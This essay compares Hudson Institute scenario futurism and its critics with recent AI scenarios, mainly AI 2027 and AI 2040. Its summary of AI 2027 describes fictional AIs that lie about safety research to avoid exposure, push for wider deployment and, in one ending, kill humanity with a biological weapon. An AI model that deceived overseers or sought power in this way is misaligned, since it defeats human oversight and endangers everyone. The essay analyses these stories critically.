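# Criticisms of Hudson Institute futurism from the 1960s to the 1980s, and whether AI scenarios repeat its blind spots

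## The Hudson Institute's futurism and the AI scenarios compared with it

The Hudson Institute is an American policy research centre that the physicist and military strategist Herman Kahn (1922–1983) co-founded in 1961. It began with defence work, but from the mid-1960s Kahn and his staff also wrote long-range studies of the world's future. These studies made Hudson the emblem of what people then called futurology, the systematic study of the future. Their main tool was the scenario, which traces a sequence of events from the present to a possible future and shows the causes and choices along the way. From the 1960s into the 1980s, critics objected that Hudson's authors saw the world from Washington's point of view, trusted technology too much, treated society as background and came from a narrow circle of men.

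Since 2024, a few small groups, most of whose members come from AI research or forecasting, have written scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence. The best known are *AI 2027* (April 2025) and *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), both from the AI Futures Project. Whether these scenarios repeat Hudson's alleged faults depends on what each scenario contains and on whom the older critics were criticizing, because many of them attacked futurology in general and used Kahn's name as shorthand for it.

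### Kahn, RAND and the turn to the future

Kahn made his name at RAND, the think tank that the US Air Force created after the Second World War, where he was a famous lecturer. The reviewer in Commentary's *Know-It-All*, a friend of Kahn's whose piece Hudson reprints on its site, remembers briefings full of facts and jokes, which the military loved. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) and *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), Kahn argued that American doctrine left the country a choice between annihilation and surrender. He thought that a nuclear war would almost certainly begin as a limited one, and that civil defence and similar measures could leave the United States viable after most such wars. The scenario method came out of this work. *Has Futurism Failed?*, by Rejeski and Olson, explains that Kahn wrote plausible stories of future conflict to draw out military planners' assumptions and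 confront them with the possible consequences of their decisions.

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports that Kahn wanted Hudson to be a "high-class RAND" and that it soon employed at least eighty people. At least some of its money came from the defence establishment. Time magazine's contemporary review of Kahn's book on the year 2000 named the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense among Hudson's clients. In the late 1960s the institute still had contracts for research on the Vietnam War, and Kahn worked on the plan to build up the South Vietnamese army while American troops withdrew. The list of clients does not show what share of Hudson's income was military or who paid for the futures work.

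Kahn's reasons for turning to the long-range future in the mid-1960s are less well documented than the turn itself. Rejeski and Olson attribute the departures from RAND to a belief that its methods could benefit society as a whole, and they name Hudson alongside two other offshoots, the Institute for the Future and the Futures Group. This explanation fits Hudson's founding in 1961 poorly, because Hudson began as a defence research organisation. It fits the following years better, when, according to the Commentary reviewer, Hudson took on a broad range of social-policy questions that gradually grew into a field of their own. (Kahn disliked the word "futurology", but it stuck to him.) Kahn also had a practical motive. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he and his co-author wrote that long-range studies gave Hudson a context for its five- to ten-year studies, which were the ones that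 influenced policy.

The other push came from outside Hudson, when the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a Commission on the Year 2000 in October 1965. The sociologist Daniel Bell led its thirty members, and the Carnegie Corporation funded it. At their first full meeting, the members decided they needed "baselines", a compilation of likely and possible developments to start arguing from. They gave the job to Kahn, a fellow member. He and Anthony J. Wiener, a sociologist on Hudson's staff, wrote a paper that appeared with the Commission's other early work in *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 issue of the Academy's journal, *Daedalus*. The full-length version came out that autumn as a book, *The Year 2000: A Framework for Speculation on the Next Thirty-Three Years*, with an introduction by Bell.

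Critics often conflated Hudson, the Commission and RAND. The Commission was a loose gathering of academics and officials. The anthropologist Margaret Mead and the political scientist Samuel Huntington both wrote for the Daedalus issue, whose editor warned that the group would never think of speaking with a single voice. Bell's own essay in the issue is much less enthusiastic about technology than Hudson's reputation would suggest. He held that no reliable methods of prediction existed, even for technology, and that the gadgets of America in 2000 would be more like those of 1967 than different. He counted four sources of social change: technology, the spread of existing goods and privileges to more people, structural shifts such as the centralisation of government, and America's relations with the rest of the world. He thought the last was perhaps the most important and certainly the hardest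 to predict. Critics who accuse "the futurists" of gadget worship therefore need to specify which futurists they mean.

After Kahn left, RAND developed other forecasting methods. In 1964 its researchers Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer introduced the Delphi technique, which pools the conclusions of many experts (more than a hundred in their study) instead of telling a story. More recently, RAND's Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed how people forecast advanced AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. In advice that resembles Kahn's, they urge officials to use such forecasts as defence planners use contingencies, preparing for plausible and grave outcomes without waiting for agreement on how likely they are.

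### How *The Year 2000* works

Kahn and Wiener built the book in layers, starting with what they called the "multifold trend", a set of thirteen long-run tendencies of Western society. They expected these to continue together for at least thirty-three years, though some might level off. The economic and technical tendencies include the growth of science and technology, industrialisation, affluence, larger cities, a smaller share of employment in farming and mining, and a greater capacity for mass destruction. Among the cultural and political ones is an increasingly "Sensate" culture, meaning a worldly, empirical and secular one. Kahn and Wiener took this idea from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin and traced the rise of such a culture back seven or eight centuries. They also expected elites everywhere to become more bourgeois, bureaucratic and meritocratic. The last tendency is the worldwide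 spread of all the others.

The "surprise-free projection" builds on this foundation. It is a baseline future in which the trends continue and nothing happens that Kahn and Wiener would find surprising. It is a little subtler than simple extrapolation because it takes account of changes they expected. In 1967, a naive extrapolation put world population in 2000 at about 7.2 billion, while their surprise-free figure was 6.4 billion. But the projection excludes by definition many things they knew could happen, including major war, revolution, depression, new mass religions, a revival of Fascism, and a China growing at ten per cent a year.

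They did not think such a future likely. They had looked back at the first two thirds of the century and listed what a similar exercise in 1900 or 1933 would have missed, which was most of what mattered, from the First World War to decolonisation. They claimed only that, among a thousand conceivable futures, the surprise-free one might have a chance well below one in a hundred and still be more probable than any other. They told sceptical readers that it was useful as a norm to compare things with and to disagree with.

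Kahn and Wiener then developed the projection into a "Standard World". They sorted countries into five classes by income per head, from preindustrial societies ($50 to $200 a year) to "postindustrial" ones (above roughly $4,000). They expected the United States, Japan and much of Western Europe to be visibly postindustrial by 2000, the Soviet Union to be entering that stage, and China and India to be partly industrialised. The rich countries would form an island of wealth amid relative misery. Most poor countries would have gained, but the absolute gap between rich and poor would have widened. Inside the rich countries, Kahn and Wiener expected most people to work in services, private firms to stop being the main source of innovation, and the values of work and achievement to erode.

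Kahn and Wiener set eight "canonical variations" around the Standard World. Two describe a more integrated world, in which the powers consult each other and control their arms, and which aims at either stability or development. Three describe an inward-looking world, almost as rich and peaceful but with little coordination. Three more describe a world in greater disarray, though no large central war has taken place. Within the last two groups, the variations differ in whether Communism is weak or dynamic, whether democratic morale holds, and whether Europe or Japan surges ahead. Kahn and Wiener therefore varied mostly the politics among the powers. In all eight variations they assumed sustained economic growth in the major countries, free movement of trade by sea and few changes of frontier, and they placed the ten largest economies at roughly the same points.

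Readers best remember the list of one hundred technical innovations. In the Daedalus paper, Kahn and Wiener called them areas in which innovation would "almost certainly occur" by 2000. The first twenty-five are items that most people would count as progress. The next twenty-five are controversial, including new surveillance techniques and cheap weapons of mass destruction. Kahn and Wiener included the other fifty because they were interesting, and to show how easily one could fill such a list. The list includes home computers, pocket telephones and direct satellite broadcasting, along with human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light the ground at night. The book adds twenty-five less likely possibilities and ten radical ones that Kahn and Wiener did not believe in.

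In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts score the hundred forecasts, and by their average ratings about 45 per cent had come true. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of them. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He grants that many items are too vague to score reliably, and that nobody polled other experts at the time, so we can't tell how hard the successes were to foresee. The friendly Commentary reviewer judges the book's broad statistical forecasts more favourably, saying that it got world population and American income per head roughly right. The same reviewer faults it for assuming that the Soviet Union would survive.

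Kahn kept publishing futurist books until he died. He wrote *Things to Come* (1972) with his Hudson colleague Barry Bruce-Briggs. *The Next 200 Years* (1976) covered two centuries and defended continued economic growth. *The Coming Boom* (1982) dealt with the near-term prospects of the American economy.

### The AI scenarios

The newer writing is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions vary; Sarma and colleagues use the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In nearly all of this literature, AGI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that happens because AI systems do the research that improves AI.

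Aschenbrenner (2024) argued for such a sequence in the essay *Situational Awareness* before anyone in this group turned it into a long story. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until it fired him in April 2024. By his account, relayed in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, it fired him for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document. He published the 165-page text two months later, alongside an investment fund for AGI, so he had a financial stake in the subject.

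He measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train the leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms add about as much again. Together they give a factor of about ten a year (10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10), or ten thousand over four years, not counting the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, he says, OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Another jump of that size would arrive by 2027 and would amount to AGI. In the explosion that follows, hundreds of millions of AGIs working on AI research could fit a decade of algorithmic progress, five orders of magnitude or more, into a year or less.

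The remaining chapters are about power. In them, American industry builds trillion-dollar computing clusters, the laboratories fail to guard their secrets from China, the "free world" has to win the race, and Washington takes charge by 2027 or 2028 through some form of government AGI project. Many of these actors reappear in *AI 2027*.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a comparable sequence as a dated narrative, in chapters that cover several months each at first and single months once the story reaches 2027. Its five authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy and had worked on AI safety; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. They worked forward from the present,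 asking at each step what would happen next, and discarded the draft and started again many times. They also drew on about twenty-five tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy, and in a footnote the AI Futures Project adds the hope that what they depict "does not come to pass". To prevent a common misreading, they added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

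AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on AIs that can speed up AI research and stays three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The scenario gives the speedup in algorithmic progress from AI assistance as a multiplier, which is 1.5 in early 2026. In the timeline accompanying the AI Futures Project's summary, the multiplier reaches 4 with AIs that outperform human programmers, 25 with AIs that outperform human AI researchers, and 2,000 with full superintelligence at the end of 2027.

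China, short of advanced chips, pools its researchers under a national champion, DeepCent, and steals OpenBrain's model. The US government draws closer to OpenBrain in response. Meanwhile, OpenBrain's newest AIs have become misaligned, meaning they have acquired goals their makers did not intend, and they begin to plot. OpenBrain's researchers discover that an AI has lied about safety research that might have exposed it. The news leaks and causes an outcry, and a small group of company leaders and defence officials has to decide whether to continue.

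The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending they carry on, because China is only months behind. The government spreads the AIs through the military and the civil service, and the AIs use the rivalry with China to argue for still wider use. The AIs oversee a rapid build-up of robots and then kill all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the government merges the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers, who switch to a design whose written reasoning people can monitor. They build a superintelligence that does what its overseers want. The overseers, a committee of company leaders and officials, now hold power over everyone else and happen to use it largely well. China's superintelligence, which is misaligned but weaker, accepts a deal.

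In their introduction to a podcast episode on the sequel to *AI 2027*, Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read the original, including Vice President Vance. Unlike *AI 2027*, the sequel, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, "*not* a prediction". In its story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

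Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but is not a listed author this time, summarises the plot in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In the late 2020s an American president offers China a joint regime for AI. Neither side trusts the other, so the deal relies on controlling chips, which only a few companies can make. The two governments take joint control of new supply, trace existing chips and move them all into data centres that each side may audit. *Plan A* estimates that this would catch 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a cheat using the rest would need more than ten years to reach a dangerous lead. That ten-year estimate sets one of the plan's deadlines. The others arise because treaties tend to collapse and because cheaper hardware will eventually make cheating easy.

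From the early 2030s both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, and in the middle of the decade they stop at roughly the level of the greatest human minds. Companies run these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals that people intend. The economy grows at double- and even triple-digit rates, and every citizen receives a dividend. Around 2040 the governments, now confident that the AIs are aligned, give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected and party leaders keep control of day-to-day policy. Superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander says the authors chose that date partly for the sake of the narrative.

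### The charges and how to test them

Four alleged blind spots run through the criticism of Hudson, and one can put each of them to the AI scenarios too.

- Hudson's authors saw the world from Washington, as a contest between great powers in which other countries had little say.
- They took the invention of a technology for its effect and passed over diffusion, the slower business of bringing it into use.
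- They let society and culture adapt to events without ever driving them.
- They were too few and too alike to notice what people with other lives would have seen.

Critics often combine the second and third charges into one of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Some of the sharpest versions came from a rival school, critical futures studies, whose members included Robert Jungk, Johan Galtung and Ossip Flechtheim. They treated the future as something to choose politically rather than predict, and like-minded critics called think-tank futurism "establishment futurology".

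No scenario can include everything, so pointing to a gap is not enough to fault one. Here, a blind spot means something that could change the outcome but that the authors omit, hold fixed, or show only as an effect and never as a cause. Deciding whether a scenario has one also requires checking whether the authors gave a reason for their choice.

Kahn and Wiener considered the possibility that China would grow at ten per cent a year but excluded it from their baseline, so it is a possibility held fixed. Including it would have changed their picture of the year 2000 a good deal, and China's economy did grow at close to that pace from about 1980. They argued that a baseline has to exclude surprises if readers are to measure surprises against it. Even if that reason is weak, excluding a possibility is a different failing from never having considered it. The erosion of the work ethic in their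 postindustrial society raises the other difficulty. They describe it as a result of affluence, but readers have to ask whether it then affects anything else, such as growth.

The third question applies differently to each text because they were written for different purposes. Kahn and Wiener offered a baseline that they expected events to upset, Aschenbrenner made an argument, and *AI 2027* gives a best guess. In *AI 2040*, the United States makes only good decisions while every other country behaves as its interests suggest. That would be an extraordinary assumption in a forecast, but *AI 2040* is a recommendation and this is its premise, as Astral Codex Ten states openly. It is therefore more useful to check how much of the plan would still work if the United States made an ordinary number of mistakes.

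## Why scenario writers defend small, detailed, technology-led stories

Kahn and Wiener made their general case for scenarios in a few pages of their 1967 book, where they listed seven benefits of the method and answered two criticisms of it. The writer Alvin Toffler reprinted those pages in *The Futurists* (1972), and they are also online as the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*.

Scenarios help counter several bad habits of thought. In the 1960s everybody agreed that the world of 2000 would be different, but people still tended to reason as though it would not be, a habit Kahn and Wiener called "carry-over" thinking. A scenario puts writer and reader in unfamiliar circumstances, makes them consider a wider range of possibilities, and dramatises the ones it covers. It also forces analysts to work out details that they could skip in an abstract argument. Kahn and Wiener noticed that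 when no set of details looks more worth studying than the others, analysts tend to study none, even though looking closely at a few arbitrary cases would help them a great deal.

A story can also show how psychological, social, economic, cultural, political and military factors affect one another, including the personality of a particular leader. It can isolate a principle that the complications of a real case would obscure. Writers can replay past crises with different outcomes, and Kahn and Wiener suggested Suez, Lebanon, Laos and Berlin. Invented case histories can partly make up for a shortage of real ones, a serious problem for anyone who studies nuclear war.

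The claim about interacting factors is in some tension with the charge that Hudson treated society as background, but it only describes what a scenario can include. Kahn and Wiener conceded in a parenthesis that scenarios "may do little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on".

Some critics had said that only a paranoid mind could invent the plots and provocations in military scenarios. Kahn and Wiener replied that such events do happen in the real world and that planners have to prepare for what can go wrong. They granted that a particular scenario might contain paranoid ideas, and said that readers should judge this by the scenario's plausibility. Other critics thought scenarios were so far from reality that they were misleading and therefore dangerous. Kahn and Wiener answered that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device", and that nobody can be sure a story has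 departed from a reality that has not happened yet. In their view, an unrealistic scenario does not discredit the method, and discussing it may at least show people why it is unrealistic.

Both replies rely on plausibility. For Kahn and Wiener, a plausible scenario starts from a reasonable version of the present, and the people in it behave as analysts and policy-makers are likely to believe people behave. This makes the audience's beliefs the standard, so a scenario built on a mistaken assumption will seem plausible to writers and readers who share it. Kahn and Wiener saw part of this problem. They warned against keeping only to plausible events and remarked that a man who knew no history might not believe any of it.

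### Kahn in front of an audience

In person, Kahn disarmed his doubters by joking at his own expense. He began *The Year 2000* (1969), a Tufts University lecture with the same title as the book, after a very flattering introduction. He said that hosts usually called him a provocative speaker, meaning that it was all right to listen but not to take him seriously, and that he would like to begin on that note. He said one reason for the studies was play. A more serious reason was that if the next decade looked safe, foreign policy should aim to make the following decade safe too, but he admitted that Hudson did not yet do the studies well enough to trust their guidance. He also told the audience that the word "scenario" had started as a way of playing down the exercise.

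Kahn also gave an example of how long-range thinking is useful. A friend was drafting a speech in which President Johnson would promise to eliminate the gap between rich and poor by the end of the century. Kahn said no programme could eliminate the gap, narrow it or even stop it from growing. Johnson could accurately promise only to slow its growth, and Kahn asked whether anyone in the hall would die on the barricades for that. He preferred the goal of tripling Latin America's income per head by 2000, which he thought feasible.

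Kahn also defends technology-led forecasting in the lecture. Every year, advisory panels asked designers what nuclear weapons would be able to do in ten years, and the designers reached the performance they had predicted in about two. A colleague of Kahn's made better forecasts by drawing a straight line on the right kind of graph paper. Kahn's explanation was that experts predict improvements to what they already know, while a trend line also includes the effect of innovations that nobody has made yet. Aschenbrenner's factor of ten a year is the same kind of argument.

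It works best for a quantity with a long record. Despite the jokes, Kahn also made flat predictions about other things. When an audience member asked about energy, he said there was no predictable shortage for the next century, since breeder reactors would make the uranium last. He was talking about how much fuel existed. The oil shortage of 1973 came from a political embargo, which no estimate of fuel reserves would have predicted.

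### Why the AI Futures Project wrote a dated story

The AI Futures Project set out to predict with *AI 2027*, which is more than Kahn and Wiener claimed for scenarios. Lifland said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the group knew of no good scenario that played events all the way through (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). Kokotajlo and colleagues call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, but they add that the US military still finds it worthwhile to game out a conflict over Taiwan. They expect concrete detail to help writers notice questions and connections they had missed, and to let everybody check years later who was right. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 on the AI Futures Project's blog.

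Kokotajlo described the drafting to the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction*, a mid-2025 interview on jasmi.news. He and Lifland worked alone for a couple of months before the others joined. He estimated that the whole scenario took five people more than half a year of full-time work. The largest round of comments came at the end of December 2024. When the story reached the stranger parts of 2027, the group stopped writing and played wargames to get ideas.

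In one game, the players had their AIs design lie detectors that worked on humans. The American and Chinese governments could then agree to a treaty, because each could test the other's leaders every day on whether they were breaking it. The president also tested his own people for loyalty. Many of them failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed. Kokotajlo says nobody in the group had been thinking about any of this beforehand. The game is a good example of what the method can add, since a list of future inventions might well have included the lie detector but would have been very unlikely to include the coup.

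Kokotajlo's account of a scenario he wrote in 2021 offers one reason for a small group that knows AI to write such a story. He told jasmi.news that the scenario held up because he had followed the field for years with forecasting in mind. He thought dozens of others could have done as well, but they were busy building AI or trying to make it safe.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander gives a reason for leaving most of society out of the story. If AIs can improve AI mainly by finding better algorithms, an intelligence explosion can run its course inside data centres in about a year, before factories and laws change much. There would be no time for a grassroots campaign or even safety legislation, so the outcome would depend on a few company insiders. This is a legitimate reason for the omission, but its strength depends on how reliable the estimate of speed is.

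The aim of accuracy also fits the race ending of *AI 2027* better than the hopeful one. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending with no particular outcome in mind, then set out to write a more hopeful branch. According to the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the scenario, the second was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

To encourage disagreement, the AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, according to its *About Us*. It also offered to bet. The invitation to critics was unusually open but produced little. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that about fifteen people had entered the scenario contest and that most of the entries were weak. The group judged them mainly on plausibility, and he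 would have taken points off one in which a speech by the Pope leads to global governance. He may have been right about that entry, but the same people who wrote *AI 2027* decided which alternatives to it were believable, so the contest had the same weakness as Kahn and Wiener's standard.

### Testing a policy by writing it out

The AI Futures Project later applied its argument to policy in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which asks anyone with a proposal for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer should ask what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

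The group thinks many proposals would fail. A call for democratic, multinational development of AGI may contain only agreeable values, much like the first draft of Johnson's speech. Retraining programmes assume that AI will be like earlier waves of automation, which would be wrong if AI can also do the jobs that people retrain for. Plans to beat China to AGI usually leave out what the United States would do with a one-year lead after winning. A treaty may work only if its members never look for a way out. Making developers legally liable for harm might prevent some risky releases, but it would not help when, in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose between using an AI it can't trust and losing a two-month lead.

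The best evidence for the test is a mistake it exposed in the group's plan. While drafting the scenario that followed *AI 2027*, the group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that outperformed human programmers. A robust agreement would need ways to verify compliance by both sides, and much of the necessary technology did not exist. The writers went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and they also changed their real policy priorities. An abstract argument for a pause could easily have left out the need for this technology.

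The group compares the written-out story to a builder's blueprint, which a client can reasonably demand but which doesn't entitle the builder to the contract. Likewise, the group doesn't claim that a proposal is good because it passes. It also admits that stories have several drawbacks. A story doesn't show which details its writers are sure of or which ones the conclusion depends on. Writers can become more confident while still confused about parts they skipped over, and they can fixate on one future and neglect others. The group therefore recommends policies that would work in many different scenarios.

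One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog said that the equilibrium test works poorly for governments whose leaders act on ego or whim. The group answered that it uses the test only as a sanity check, and that a plan may rely on irrational behaviour if its author argues for that openly. Another reader objected that every concrete scenario contains unstated assumptions about who is allowed to decide and who can overrule them.

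### One possibility, read as a forecast

Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true as written. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. After reading a description of a woman called Linda, most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Marcus supposes that *AI 2027* needs eight developments, each with a 5 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance of all eight is 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion.

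This result depends almost entirely on numbers Marcus picked for illustration. The developments also depend on each other, because an AI that speeds up research makes the next advance more likely. If each had an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all eight would be 0.8^8, or about 17 per cent. Both figures cover only one of the routes by which AI could cause a catastrophe. Kokotajlo agrees that the chance of exactly this story is extremely small. The calculation is a good reason not to take the plot literally, but it is little help in judging the general danger.

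Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that most people do not take *AI 2027* literally, but later news coverage gives some reason to doubt this. Semafor describes it as "a gloomy prediction" that humanity does not survive if AI progress continues unchecked, and Axios calls it a report "predicting dire outcomes". These descriptions are partly right, since the group did aim to predict, but they omit the ending in which people survive.

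The date caused more trouble. On 22 November 2025, nearly eight months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues put a note on the front page distinguishing the group's most likely year (its mode) from its median. A footnote had explained the distinction from early on. The two can differ a good deal. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and smaller chances in later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50 per cent, and there is a 70 per cent chance that AGI comes after 2027. Kokotajlo later told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that his median at publication had been 2028, and that he remembered Lifland's as 2030 or 2032.

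The footnote was much less prominent than the year in the scenario's title, and it did not end the confusion. When the group published a new forecasting model, newspapers including the Guardian and the Washington Post compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change of view look larger than it was. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but conceded that they had not reported their old medians "very prominently".

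Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) had already warned policymakers who used fictional AI scenarios not to anchor on specific ones or adopt the assumptions embedded in them. One remedy is to publish several stories at once, as the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, does with scenarios that differ in their assumptions about AI progress and the concentration of power. Kokotajlo also wants more branches, and thinks a real tree of scenarios would remove the illusion of certainty.

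### What the detail leaves untested

A scenario writer can answer a charge of false certainty by calling the story one possibility among many, but the story may still leave out whatever will decide the outcome. Adding more scenarios helps only if they vary the missing factor. Kahn and Wiener wrote eight variations on their Standard World, and economic growth continued in all of them.

Defenders answer the charge of omission by arguing that writing in detail reveals what is missing, as it did with the lie detectors and the treaty checks. Both came up because the story had reached a point where somebody needed them. But writers don't test a premise this way if they settle it before the difficult part begins, however much detail they add afterwards.

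The published version of *AI 2027*, for example, has essentially no meaningful regulation, which Kokotajlo described as "reading the tea leaves on the trends". He told jasmi.news that, as he recalled, an earlier draft had SB 1047 pass. This was a Californian bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The group wrote supplements on computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, AI goals and security, but none on politics.

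The AI Futures Project's scenario does include plenty of political detail. Its footnotes specify that OpenBrain's secure inner circle in 2027 consists of 200 company staff and 50 officials, including 15 from the White House and 10 from the Department of Defense. The scenario takes only a couple of lines to explain that Congress and the courts do not step in because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. The headcount makes the scene feel thoroughly researched, but it has no bearing on whether that explanation is right.

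The wargames can't test the premise either, at least in the form that the AI Futures Project offers to the public. Play starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The group starts there partly because it thinks major government intervention unlikely any earlier. Players can therefore discover what governments might do from that point on, but not whether an earlier law would have given them a different starting position. (The AI's arrival by that date is a premise of the game too, but the group argues for it separately in its timelines forecast.)

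An earlier disclosure law could have mattered a good deal. In the story, OpenBrain keeps its strongest systems to itself and cites their danger as a reason not to inform the public, who learn of the misaligned AI through a leak. If a law had required developers to report such systems and publish their safety cases (the arguments for why a system is safe), outsiders might have learned of the danger months sooner, before the gap in the race with China had narrowed to a few weeks or months. Alexander himself writes in Astral Codex Ten that compulsory safety cases would raise the number of people checking a company's plans from tens to hundreds.

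*AI 2027* holds regulation fixed although it could change the outcome, and the group justifies this with an informal reading of political trends. *AI 2040* gives governments a much earlier role, but Kokotajlo and colleagues offer it as a recommendation, so its plot isn't evidence of what governments are likely to do. Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, as he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. A better test would be to write a branch of *AI 2027* that begins in 2025 with a disclosure law in force, and to work out at each step what OpenBrain does next.

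## The objection that forecasts serve and strengthen those in power

Some of Kahn's European contemporaries worried more about whom forecasters worked for than about what they left out. The most persistent was Robert Jungk, a German journalist who had fled the Nazis and later became a leader of the international peace movement. He thought governments, armies and large companies were taking over the study of the future and would use it to get the future they wanted. If he was right, filling the gaps in a scenario would not help much, because a more thorough scenario would be even more useful to those institutions.

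### Jungk, Flechtheim and the ownership of the future

In May 1965 Jungk reported on a meeting of forecasters for the West German weekly Die Zeit, under a headline about where the "rocket of state" was heading. According to the historian Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, Jungk described a new Wild West in which the forecasters were cowboys or, worse, social engineers trying to manipulate events to fit their science. He also thought they were dangerously close to bringing about the world conflict they kept predicting.

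It is unclear exactly which forecasters Jungk meant. Andersson says he was writing from a conference at Yale Law School that RAND's Helmer and Gordon attended. But according to the article's subtitle, the meeting was in Paris, and her footnote dates the Yale conference to December 1965, seven months after the article appeared. She does not name Kahn among the participants, so the article is poor evidence of what Jungk thought about Hudson.

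Jungk did not object to forecasting itself. He expected it to become powerful, so he had good reason to care who controlled it. Andersson reads his 1952 bestseller about the United States, *Tomorrow Is Already Here*, as a scathing attack, in which RAND's giant computer stands for a civilisation that has handed its future to soulless machines. But Eberspächer (2011), in *Zukunftsforscher in Anführungszeichen*, also finds some admiration in the book. Jungk wrote respectfully of an engineer whose forecasts had come fully true in 76 per cent of cases and partly true in the rest. In 1965, the year of the Die Zeit article, he predicted that by 1985 at the latest futurologists would have very exact hypotheses, updated almost continuously from billions of facts.

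Serious research on the future was expensive, as Jungk (1967) explained in *The Need for Social Invention*, the record of a discussion at the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, an American think tank. It required enormous amounts of data and specialists to evaluate them, so governments, military establishments and large firms had done almost all the important work. He called this "a dangerous monopoly" because smaller groups could not argue with the results on equal terms, and he compared it to a contest in which one side has telescopes and the other relies on its own eyes.

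Jungk wanted trade unions, universities and parliaments to set up "look-out" groups that anyone could consult for little or no money. He also suggested that three agencies separately study the same problem for the United Nations. When someone asked whether a civilian RAND would keep RAND's assumptions, he agreed that an intellectual elite might still impose its image of the future on everyone else.

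He knew this inequality at first hand. The institute for the future that he co-founded in Vienna in 1965 could not afford permanent staff, while Hudson employed at least eighty people. Eberspächer quotes a 1967 newspaper headline about the Vienna institute's "only 32 m²" of space.

Ossip Flechtheim, a Marxist political scientist who had also fled the Nazis, first used the word "futurology" in print in 1943, while in exile in the United States. He later developed it into a plan for a discipline comprising the theory of forecasts, the theory of planning, and a philosophical critique of the future. At the start of *Futurologie* (1968), he compared definitions from two reference books. The West German one defined futurology as the systematic and critical analysis of future issues, while the East German one defined it as the attempts of bourgeois scientists and planners in imperialist states to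 forecast how capitalism would develop.

Flechtheim saw the future as something rival powers fought over, and by Andersson's account he regarded both blocs as equally totalitarian. He thought forecasting was deeply conservative, because people who extend present trends also extend the destructive ones. In his view, a proper futurology would ask which futures were desirable as well as which were likely, and would show that goals such as an endless arms race were irrational.

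Flechtheim directed this criticism at forecasting in general, but it fits Hudson's surprise-free projection well. The trends the projection extends include a growing capacity for mass destruction. Kahn and Wiener could reply that they were describing this trend, not recommending it. But a planner who uses the projection as a baseline may well ask how to live with weapons of mass destruction before asking how to get rid of them.

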